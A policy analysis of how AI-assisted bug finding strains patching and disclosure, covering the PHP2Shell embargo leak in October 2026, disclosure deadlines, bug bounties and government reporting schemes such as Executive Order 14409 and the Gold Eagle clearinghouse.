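The cluster of failures is weaker evidence of a common cause than it may seem. Today Headline's *Increasing reliance on complex technology leaves banks vulnerable* reports that Barclays had 33 system failures between January 2023 and February 2025, while HSBC and Santander had 32 each, which is nearly four a month across the three banks. Reporters were probably also quicker to notice smaller failures after those at Microsoft and the FAA.

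### The cost of hurried repair

The November failures are better evidence of the cost of an outage than of the cost of hurried patching. The most detailed estimates are for the FAA's ground stop. The Straits Times' *US air travel largely returns to normal as funding fight brews* reports that the brokerage Bernstein expected the four largest US airlines to lose $345 million in earnings. News Radio 570 WWNC's *FAA Ground Stop Costs Airlines Up To $430 Million* (2026) gives a higher figure for major airlines.

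Passengers lost more than the airlines did. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated their costs at over $1.9 billion (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*). It counted delays and cancellations from 13 to 16 November beyond the usual daily number, then added up lost time, hotels, meals, transport and abandoned trips. Together, airlines and passengers lost roughly $2.3 billion. Much of this is the value of people's time, which would not appear in any company's accounts. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also spoke of "billions", but he was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system.

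A bad security patch to an equally important system could plausibly do as much damage. The CrowdStrike failure is the closest real example, because it began with an update to security software. It also forced firms to do millions of hours of manual work, which at $100 an hour comes to $100 million for every million hours. Most failures cost far less. Barclays faced up to £7.5 million in compensation for a three-day outage in 2025, though that excludes customers' uncompensated losses.

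A firm deciding how soon to install a patch must weigh the risk of an outage against the risk of a break-in. Suppose a patch has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage that costs £200,000. Installing it at once then costs £1,000 on average. A week of testing cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000 and the average cost to £200. Waiting therefore saves £800, but is worthwhile only if the extra week raises the chance of a £10 million break-in by less than 0.008%. If attackers are already using the flaw on internet-facing machines, the added risk will usually exceed that limit, so the firm should patch at once. For an airline whose outage would cost £20 million, the limit is 0.8%, so it has a much stronger reason to test first.

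If many firms rush to install the same patch on the same night, a mistake in it affects them all, as happened with CrowdStrike's update. If they spread the installation over several days, firms that install later can learn from the first failures. But a staggered rollout can miss defects like the one behind Microsoft's outage, which appeared only under an unusual load, long after the rollout had ended.

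How much of these costs comes from AI discovery is still unknown. There is no public estimate of what the NSA outage cost, and HeadTopics describes the other disruption from the PHP patches as limited. The billions lost in the ground stop do not belong in the total.

### Prices for flaws and security work

Pesoli and colleagues collected figures showing that Crowdfense, the broker that offered up to $7 million for iPhone attacks in 2024, also offered up to $5 million for attacks on Android phones and up to $3 million for attacks on Chrome. They also calculate that Claude Opus 4.6 produced crude Firefox exploits for about $2,000 each in computing costs. Those exploits worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. Most of the gap between $2,000 and $3 million reflects the reliability and secrecy that a broker pays for.

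Defenders' costs fall within a narrower range. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each cost at most about $400 to $800. People then have to check the results. An earlier search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 for each accepted flaw. The range is wide because they had to assume both the hours and the wages.

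Unchecked reports of software flaws will probably lose value, while those that come with a reliable test and a usable patch will probably gain it. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024, and has since adjusted its rewards to favour the most useful kinds of report. Researchers who relied on easily found flaws for income may earn less, and some have already moved to code that Mythos Preview had not searched.

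Prices for finished exploits are harder to predict. The 2024 offers predate models that can write working exploits for well-defended software, so they do not show whether those models have lowered prices. If a model could also make an exploit work reliably on many versions of the target software, the price could fall steeply.

This channel is probably small compared with the others. Google's bounties for a year come to less than 1% of the estimated cost of the ground stop. Higher pay for security work also differs from damage because someone receives the money. If a bank pays its engineers an extra £1 million to check patches, the engineers gain what the bank loses, and the economy loses the other work they would have done.

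## Coordinated disclosure when flaws are found in bulk

Instead of coordinating disclosure with a program's maker, a finder can publish a flaw immediately or keep it secret. Immediate publication lets users protect themselves, for instance by switching the program off, but it tells attackers about the flaw before anyone has a patch. Secrecy doesn't help attackers, but they may find the flaw anyway, and a maker who expects no publicity may never fix it. Coordinated disclosure therefore usually comes with a deadline, after which the finder publishes even if the maker has no patch.

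AI makes the disclosure deadline harder to set. The software's maker should get less time if other people with similar models are likely to find the same flaw soon, but a volunteer maintainer with two hundred other reports to read needs more.

### What the deadline is for

Ninety days became the conventional deadline for a patch after Google's Project Zero adopted it in 2014, though the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that handles reports of flaws, normally publishes after 45 days. If a maker meets Project Zero's deadline, the team usually gives users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the details.

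*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software company that chooses when to release a patch and a public body that chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. Patching faster costs the company more, and the company bears only part of its customers' losses. Left alone, it typically patches later than would be best for everyone, so the public body shortens the secret period to get the patch out sooner.

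Suppose a secret flaw costs a company's customers an average of $10,000 a day, because some attackers may already know about it, and the company bears a fifth of that. Finishing the patch a day sooner would cost $5,000 in overtime and save the company only $2,000, so it doesn't hurry. If there is a deadline after which the flaw will be made public, missing it would raise the losses to $100,000 a day and the company's share to $20,000, so the company will pay for the overtime to finish in time. But if the deadline is so early that each day saved costs $30,000, the company will miss it, and the losses will be $100,000 a day until the patch is ready.

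Evidence suggests that publicity makes companies release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that vendors were about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. Disclosure deadlines suit volunteer maintainers less well. They have no sales to lose and usually no budget for overtime, so a deadline may change little except when attackers learn of the flaw.

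### Rediscovery during the wait

The 90-day convention worked tolerably well while rediscovery was rare, reports were few, and attackers needed time to turn a patch into an exploit.

If there is a fixed chance r each day that a hostile party independently rediscovers a flaw, the chance of rediscovery within t days is 1 − (1 − r)^t.

| Daily chance of hostile rediscovery | Within 14 days | Within 90 days |
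| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.016% (about 5.7% a year) | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 1% | 13% | 60% |

The top row uses the older estimate for privately held zero-days, at which a 90-day wait is fairly safe. If the rate is 1% a day, attackers will probably find the flaw before the deadline. Nobody has measured the current rate, and it surely varies, since a flaw that a single scan can find is at much greater risk than one that took a thousand runs to find.

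Even a low rate of discovery by attackers matters when there are many flaws. Suppose all 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November and that had no known patch were real. If attackers had a 0.1% chance of finding each flaw on any given day, they would find about 380 of them within 90 days.

Once a patch is released, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users update. In July 2026, two flaws in WordPress, the most widely used website software, became public on the same day as their patches. Tenable (2026), a security company, reports that exploits circulated within hours and that WordPress forced automatic updates on the affected sites it still supported. Keeping the flaws secret for longer would not have given those sites more time to install the patches.

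### Deadlines that nobody can meet

When a project receives more reports than it can patch in time, shortening the disclosure deadline from 90 days to 14 means that more flaws are published without a patch. Suppose a project receives 100 reports of real flaws on one day and can patch four a week. With a 90-day deadline, it patches 51 in time and the finder publishes the other 49 without a patch. With a 14-day deadline, it patches eight and the finder publishes the other 92.

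Publishing a flaw lets any attacker learn of it. If it stays private, there is a 40% chance that attackers won't find it within 90 days, even if they have a 1% chance of finding it each day. A shorter disclosure deadline therefore helps only if it gets the patch finished sooner or gives users another way to protect themselves.

In Anthropic's scan, strict enforcement of the 90 days would have put nearly 1,000 flaws with no known patch on public display.

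AI companies have different rules on disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's policy for flaws that its models find sets a default deadline of 90 days, and the company usually waits 45 days after a patch before publishing technical details. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 set no default deadline. Having no deadline gives overloaded maintainers more time, but it also removes the pressure to patch that a deadline creates in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, and outsiders can't tell whether a finder is waiting deliberately or has forgotten the flaw.

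In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the disclosure deadline expires. The announcement includes no technical details. It gives companies that build on the product time to prepare, but it may also show an attacker with a capable model where to search.

### How researchers found PHP2Shell

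The two critical PHP flaws that developers patched on 21 October 2026 are the best-documented test of an embargo on flaws that AI helped to find. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. According to Sundararajan, two groups found them with AI, the details leaked, OpenAI publicized the news, and volunteers had to write patches in a hurry. Accounts from the PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's development, and from the finders differ from Sundararajan's in several places.

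A contract developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024 while repairing faults from an outside audit, according to the PHP project's account, as relayed in @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). Nobody had a concrete way to attack the flaw. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, and the developers could not agree on one. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) reports that the Foundation now describes the delay as a structural failure.

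On 30 July 2026 OpenAI invited the security firm Calif to join Patch the Planet, its programme for finding flaws in open-source software. On 1 August, according to Calif's timeline as summarised in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), Calif researcher Ryan Austin found several ways to attack PHP. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August, and PHP confirmed on 15 August that the demonstration attack worked. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, says it found its first flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August.

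The PHP project also credits OpenAI with independently reporting the same cause as Calif on 11 August. Some of the faulty code dated from 2012, yet three organisations reported closely related problems within 13 days. This suggests rediscovery can now be very fast, but the three searches were not fully independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's programme with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used the same model alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

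The finders give different accounts of how much AI contributed. Wiz says the models let one researcher do in a week what would have taken a large team months. Austin says he used no models or tools that others could not get. He was at first unsure whether the AI had made a mistake and checked the result himself, according to Fakti.bg's *Dropped out of school at 13, he discovered a critical PHP vulnerability* (2026). These accounts are compatible if AI mainly saved experts time, but they do not show that a beginner could have done the same.

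### How the embargo broke

PHP had planned to release the patches on 22 October, and had given them to Linux distributions and other suppliers in advance so that everyone could update at the same time. Secrecy lasted about ten weeks, then broke down within a day. *PHP2Shell*, by Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, combines the Foundation's timeline with what Fastly saw on its own network.

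| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP warns users and moves the release forward to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 20 October, about 23:00 | Advice given to a few infrastructure providers may have leaked |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
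| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes programs that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's scheduled release of the patches |

Sundararajan writes that details of how to carry out the attack leaked well before the patch, but the Foundation says the first leak contained no technical details. In its account, relayed by Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the Foundation puts more weight on Calif's video, which encouraged people to work out the method, and on Chainguard's early release, which let attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

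A self-employed consultant posted the CVE numbers on a forum to warn other PHP users, and says his contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, believed attackers were already trying to use the flaws. He apologised for breaking the embargo but denied that this had harmed other defenders, and called the evidence needed for such a decision a grey area (24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*).

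He may have been partly right. Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the leak, against a decoy server it runs to attract attackers. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Amazon says it does not know how the attacker learned of the flaw. The source could have been an earlier leak or another rediscovery. One attempt against a decoy also does not show that attackers were breaking into real servers.

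OpenAI's public post probably did less damage than Sundararajan's account implies. It spread the news beyond security specialists, but according to Fastly, the Foundation's timeline does not list the post among the disclosures that undermined the embargo. OpenAI said it had spent the previous two months leading a coalition of researchers and security companies that worked on the flaws.

Even protecting customers early can reveal a flaw. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Cloudflare says its firewall began blocking known attacks about nine hours before the public release. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that attackers can probe such a firewall rule and infer the flaw from the requests it blocks. Fastly competes with Cloudflare, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the mechanism is plausible.

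### Old versions and a surge of attempts

PHP's regular releases covered only version 8.2 and later. About 27% of PHP websites still ran version 7 and nearly 8% ran version 5, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*. Volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý helped provide updates for older versions, and PHP's *News Archive* (2026) records that its security team adapted the fix for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. Those adaptations came as source code, which the owner of a small website may not know how to use.

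Neither side had much spare capacity. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). One popular volunteer-run source of PHP packages had no update on the day of the release, and Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) advised that source's users to get the patch elsewhere.

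A security specialist quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* said that attack attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes of the announcement and soon reached millions. Not all such traffic was hostile. By midday on 22 October, Fastly had stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third came from tools that described themselves as defensive checks. In the hour that Fastly examined, at least 98% of the requests matching two patterns that defenders were using to spot PHP2Shell attacks came from an older, unrelated attack.

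Most of the public exploits also failed on real systems, because servers load programs at unpredictable memory locations, which an attacker has to discover. Three weeks after the patch, a consultant told ITPro (*The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*) that there had been only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. Some experts called the threat overblown.

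Later reports described more serious attacks. *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point found attacks on its own network gateways from 30 October, some of which installed tools for hidden access or destruction. *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that suspected Chinese hackers used PHP2Shell to enter a network affiliated with the US government. It also cites data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that more than half of the exposed servers remained unpatched on 19 November. Most of the known harm therefore came after the patch was released, on machines that had not installed it. A perfectly kept embargo would have prevented the confusion of 20 and 21 October, but probably little of this harm.

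Some commentators called the month "Black October". The label also covers weak security keys that could have let attackers impersonate websites, a critical flaw in the programming platform GitLab, and a break-in at LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert* warns against counting a website as hacked when its owner took it offline as a precaution. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. The label fairly describes how busy the month was, but it groups together incidents with different causes.

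### Shorter and variable deadlines

PHP's developers released the patch 71 days after Calif's first report, well within a 90-day deadline. A 14-day deadline would have made the flaws public on 25 August, only ten days after the developers learned that the attack worked. They still had to choose a fix that would not break other people's programs, and suppliers had to build and test their own versions. A flat 14-day rule would therefore almost certainly have done more harm than the leak did.

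But 71 days was also long enough for an attacker to learn of the flaw, if Amazon's finding is right. A deadline that depends on events would deal with this better than a fixed one. Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. PHP also reserved the right to release its patches early if details became public or attacks began, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. If Amazon had recognised the 17 October attempt that day and told PHP, PHP would have had a reason to release the patches early.

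Deadlines can also be shorter when users can protect themselves without a patch. Arora, Telang and Xu reached this conclusion in their model, but warned that users who cannot apply the workaround may end up worse off. PHP took a similar approach to a related flaw on 23 October, when it told users which setting to switch off and left the patch for the next regular release, on 19 November. That was reasonable because an attack needed an unlikely combination of settings.

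The last stage of an embargo may be the most important to shorten, because that is when the most people know about the flaw. If each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3% with 30 people and about 26% with 300. Telling fewer suppliers reduces that risk but leaves more users without a ready update on release day. Akamai, another company that protects websites, points out in *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* that the sharing rules are not legally binding and work only because the participants want them to. Maintaining that cooperation gets harder as more firms gain from being first.

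### Sending reports in batches

A finder with hundreds of flaws can agree with the maintainers on how many to send each month, starting with the most dangerous. The 90-day disclosure period could then start when the maintainers accept a flaw for repair, so that they do not face a hundred deadlines at once. The finder would keep the remaining reports until it was time to send them, and someone would still have to decide the order.

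Batching fixes also helps users. On 19 November PHP fixed 18 flaws, seven of them critical, in one regular release. A hospital could test and install the whole set in one evening instead of restarting its servers 18 times.

Releasing patches in batches delays them. If patches become ready at a steady rate and a project releases them every four weeks, each patch waits two weeks on average. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of rediscovering a flaw, the wait adds a risk of about 1.4% per flaw, which is probably acceptable in exchange for fewer updates. At 1% per day, it adds about 13%, which would be hard to justify for a flaw that lets strangers take over a server. A sensible policy would batch patches for minor flaws and those that can be exploited only in unusual settings, and release patches for the worst flaws separately.

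Batching also works badly when several finders don't coordinate. If five companies each limit themselves to sending a project ten reports a month, the project still receives 50. In an article whose abstract appears in Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, former White House cybersecurity official Melissa Hathaway calls for governments and industry to coordinate patching. The American plan for a clearinghouse is based on similar reasoning.

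### Reports that include a tested patch

A report is more useful if it comes with a test that demonstrates the flaw and a patch that makes the test fail. The maintainer then doesn't have to reproduce the problem or write the first draft of the fix. This should help most with simple mistakes that have one obvious fix, such as a missing check on a file's size.

AI-written fixes would have helped less with PHP2Shell. The developers already had several proposed fixes in 2024 but no way to choose between them, and more proposals would not have settled whether PHP should run slower or break old extensions. The Foundation says it is changing its procedures so that difficult problems reach its leadership sooner, which seems a better remedy for that kind of delay.

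Test code is also risky, because it is an exploit or close to one. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers never to run such code directly on their own machines. Someone posing as a helpful researcher could otherwise use a bug report to attack them. Maintainers need an isolated place to run the tests, and small projects may need help setting one up.

### Filters, fees and the end of curl's bounty

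By the October release, PHP had published 15 CVEs since July. It had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. If each took two hours to dismiss, together they took at least 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's full-time work.

The PHP Foundation offers to take over some of this work from volunteers. With a grant from Alpha-Omega, it has formed an Ecosystem Security Team that includes volunteers and also scans PHP projects for flaws (PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026)). Maintainers can forward large numbers of poor AI-written reports to the team or ask it for a second opinion when a reporter disputes a decision. Human filtering is slow, but an automatic filter could discard an important report without anyone noticing. Even people can miss a serious flaw, as PHP's developers did in 2024 when they set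 aside the signs of PHP2Shell because nobody could show an attack.

A refundable deposit would discourage people who send reports in the hope of a lucky payment. Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw, and a careless reporter is right 5% of the time. Each report earns him $25 on average, and AI lets him write it with almost no effort. If he must pay a $30 deposit that he loses when he is wrong, he instead loses an average of $3.50 per report. A careful researcher who is right 80% of the time still makes an average of $394. But a deposit also turns away people who report flaws as a favour, or who live where sending $30 abroad is difficult, and some of them might publish the flaw instead.

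Daniel Stenberg ended the cURL project's bug bounty at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send in careless reports. The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but he reported that the share of submissions that proved real had fallen from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

The reports improved by March, but better AI models arrived in the same months, so it is impossible to tell how much ending the payments contributed. People also kept finding real vulnerabilities in cURL, so the project evidently did not need a bounty to attract their help.

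Bug bounties made the most sense when finding flaws was a scarce skill. If AI lets researchers find 100 real flaws a month in a project that pays $500 for each, the project owes $50,000 a month and still has nobody to repair them. The same money would pay several maintainers. A bounty may still be worthwhile for a well-funded company that can repair the flaws it pays for, particularly if it pays only for reports with a working test. Bounties also give researchers a legal buyer for flaws they could otherwise sell to a broker, which remains a reason to pay even when flaws are easy to find.

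## Telling governments about capabilities and flaws

Every extra person who knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, as PHP's developers found. Governments still want early notice. They ask AI developers to warn officials when a new model has a dangerous ability, such as writing working exploits, and to let officials test the model before release. They also ask anyone who finds a flaw to report it to an agency.

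Public debate often fails to distinguish between warning governments about a model's capabilities, giving testers access to the model, and reporting unpatched flaws, although these carry different risks. A thief gains little from a warning that a model is good at hacking. Testers may receive the model with its safeguards removed, and that version would be worth stealing. A report of an unpatched flaw is the easiest to misuse, because a reader can start writing an exploit the same day.

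### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, on warnings and testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to prepare two things with other agencies (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

One was a classified benchmarking process, which tests a model's cyber abilities against a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is called a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and others.

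The other was a voluntary framework for developers. They can ask whether a model they are still building is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The section places duties on agencies but none on developers. It explicitly does not create a compulsory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model. The order gives the NSA no power to stop the release of a model it finds dangerous.

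Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training their models on the questions and foreign governments from learning what American officials consider dangerous. But the threshold is secret too, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer may have to ask whether the framework applies to its model. Outsiders also can't check that the NSA treats every company alike, which matters because the administration is in open dispute with one of them, Anthropic.

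### What the 30 days come before

Summaries of the order differ on which release the review precedes. The order's wording is "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it the same way. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) puts the review 30 days before a full public release. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the period once as "before deployment" and once as before release to trusted partners.

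Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order's text, the government can have the model from 1 September, a month before the banks and three months before the public. On NTD's reading, it would get the model on 1 November, a month after the banks. The order sets no minimum time between partner and public access, so the developer could release the model to everyone a day after its partners get it.

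Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A month is probably enough to learn whether a model is dangerous, since Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours in the test on classified American systems. But that is far too short to repair the flaws such a model can find. Maintainers patched about 23 of the flaws found by Anthropic's open-source scan each week, so in a month they would patch about 100 of the thousands reported.

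### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that officials had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). They presented it to AI companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order classifies the tests but not the framework.

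The companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* also lists Microsoft. Companies that weren't briefed have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

People briefed on the meeting told Axios that the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art".

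Leaving out open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because early testing could matter most for them. If a test goes badly, a company can restrict a closed model even after it goes on sale, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A voluntary American framework was unlikely to include Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, but it could have covered open models from American companies. CAISI can still test an open model after its release, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then the result can't affect the decision to release it.

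The government was already testing unreleased models before the order. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, which the companies later renegotiated. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, because safeguards can hide a model's ability to write exploits.

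Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as every major American frontier lab, but the list omits Meta and Nvidia, which attended the August meeting. It also says that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Semafor expected the new framework to resemble the existing evaluations. If so, the framework mainly adds a few companies, a secret threshold and a larger role for the NSA. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has only a consulting role under the order, and it is unclear whose judgment would prevail if CAISI and the NSA disagreed about a model.

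### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The order also required the Treasury to form a central clearinghouse to collect reports of individual flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, with CISA and the Department of Defense as partners. The order gives the NSA a consulting role.

Gold Eagle's software takes in reports, checks whether they are valid and removes duplicates. A report that meets the standards for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE, a platform CISA uses to connect finders with software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Staff at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center handle the disclosure. Gold Eagle is also supposed to stop agencies and companies from scanning the same code twice, and to tell operators which patches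 to install first.

Nobody has to report flaws to the White House's Gold Eagle initiative. It coordinates repairs but can't order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, which runs its own coordination project, doubts that many people will go to Gold Eagle first when they find a flaw. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), he said the initiative would be useful for flaws that need national coordination.

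Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, sees "real value" in removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she says the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months before a person reads them. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Gold Eagle could therefore end up with the same backlog as the maintainers it is meant to help.

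Companies also worry about being sued. A bank that reports a flaw in its own payment system creates evidence that it knew of the danger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such information, but when Gold Eagle started, those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. A company deciding whether to share flaws for years to come needs more than a few months of protection. A White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

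### How US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw

An agency that learns of a flaw can tell the software's maker or keep it for spying. The United States makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter that the White House published in November 2017. ("Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies.)

An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies have five working days to object. If the agencies can't agree, the case goes to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies, which can decide by majority vote. The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board favours disclosure, the software's maker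 should hear about the flaw within seven working days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

AI should make the board more likely to disclose flaws, because a flaw that a commercial model can find is unlikely to stay secret. It also gives the board many more flaws to review. The government told Congress that it had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it had kept secret. A board that handles dozens of flaws a year can't debate thousands one by one, so it would need a default rule, such as disclosing any flaw that a commercially available model can find.

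Under the charter, flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure don't go through this process. A report to Gold Eagle should therefore go to the maker without a vote. But someone at an agency could still use the flaw until a patch arrives. The NSA helps shape the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign networks, reportedly with Anthropic's model. A published ban on using Gold Eagle reports in operations would ease this worry, although outsiders could hardly check whether the agency obeyed it. The charter is also presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A 2017 bill would have written the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

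### Compulsory reporting in China and the European Union

Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within two days of learning of it. The ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national response team. Nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or people, except the product's maker. In 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company told the overseas maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging library, about a severe flaw without promptly telling the ministry.

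In 2023 the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, found that reports also reached bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In 2022 Microsoft had argued that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. Both findings are circumstantial, because neither the council nor Microsoft traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. But AI would make the rule more useful to spies. A company that searched its products with GLM-5.3 and found 500 flaws would have to report them all within two days, long before it could patch them.

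The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires much less. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to report a flaw only when they learn that attackers are using it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them to its counterparts in other countries, but may delay this on security grounds. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover.

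Attackers are known to have quickly exploited only about 1% of recent CVEs. If that share held for the company with 500 flaws, it would have to report about five of them in Europe. This limits the number of secret flaws that officials hold, but they learn of each one only after some attackers know about it. Even so, more than 50 security specialists warned in a 2023 open letter that the 24-hour rule would give dozens of government agencies access to unpatched flaws.

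| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How soon | What the recipient may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | AI developers that choose to | Models that may pass the threshold | The NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Test the model, but not block it under the order |
| Gold Eagle | Companies and researchers that choose to | Individual flaws | The Treasury and CISA | No deadline | Check and rank flaws and coordinate repair, but not order it |
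| US equities process | Federal agencies | Unpublished flaws they find | A board of agencies | As soon as practicable | Tell the maker or keep the flaw secret |
| China's 2021 rules | Suppliers of network products | Every flaw they learn of in their products | The industry ministry | Two days | Share reports with other state bodies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | Flaws under attack | A national response team and ENISA | 24 hours | Warn other national teams, or delay doing so |

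### What a government can add

Governments sometimes know things that a software maker doesn't. Their spies may have learnt which industries a foreign state plans to attack, and their regulators may know which water companies run an affected controller. Officials can use this knowledge to tell a maintainer which of 50 flaws to repair first. If nobody can patch a machine, they can also advise its owner on how to isolate it. Lorenc says government has a "really important role" in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

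A clearinghouse might also have helped with PHP2Shell. An office that had seen both the finders' overlapping reports and Amazon's record of an early attack attempt could have warned PHP that attackers probably knew about the flaw.

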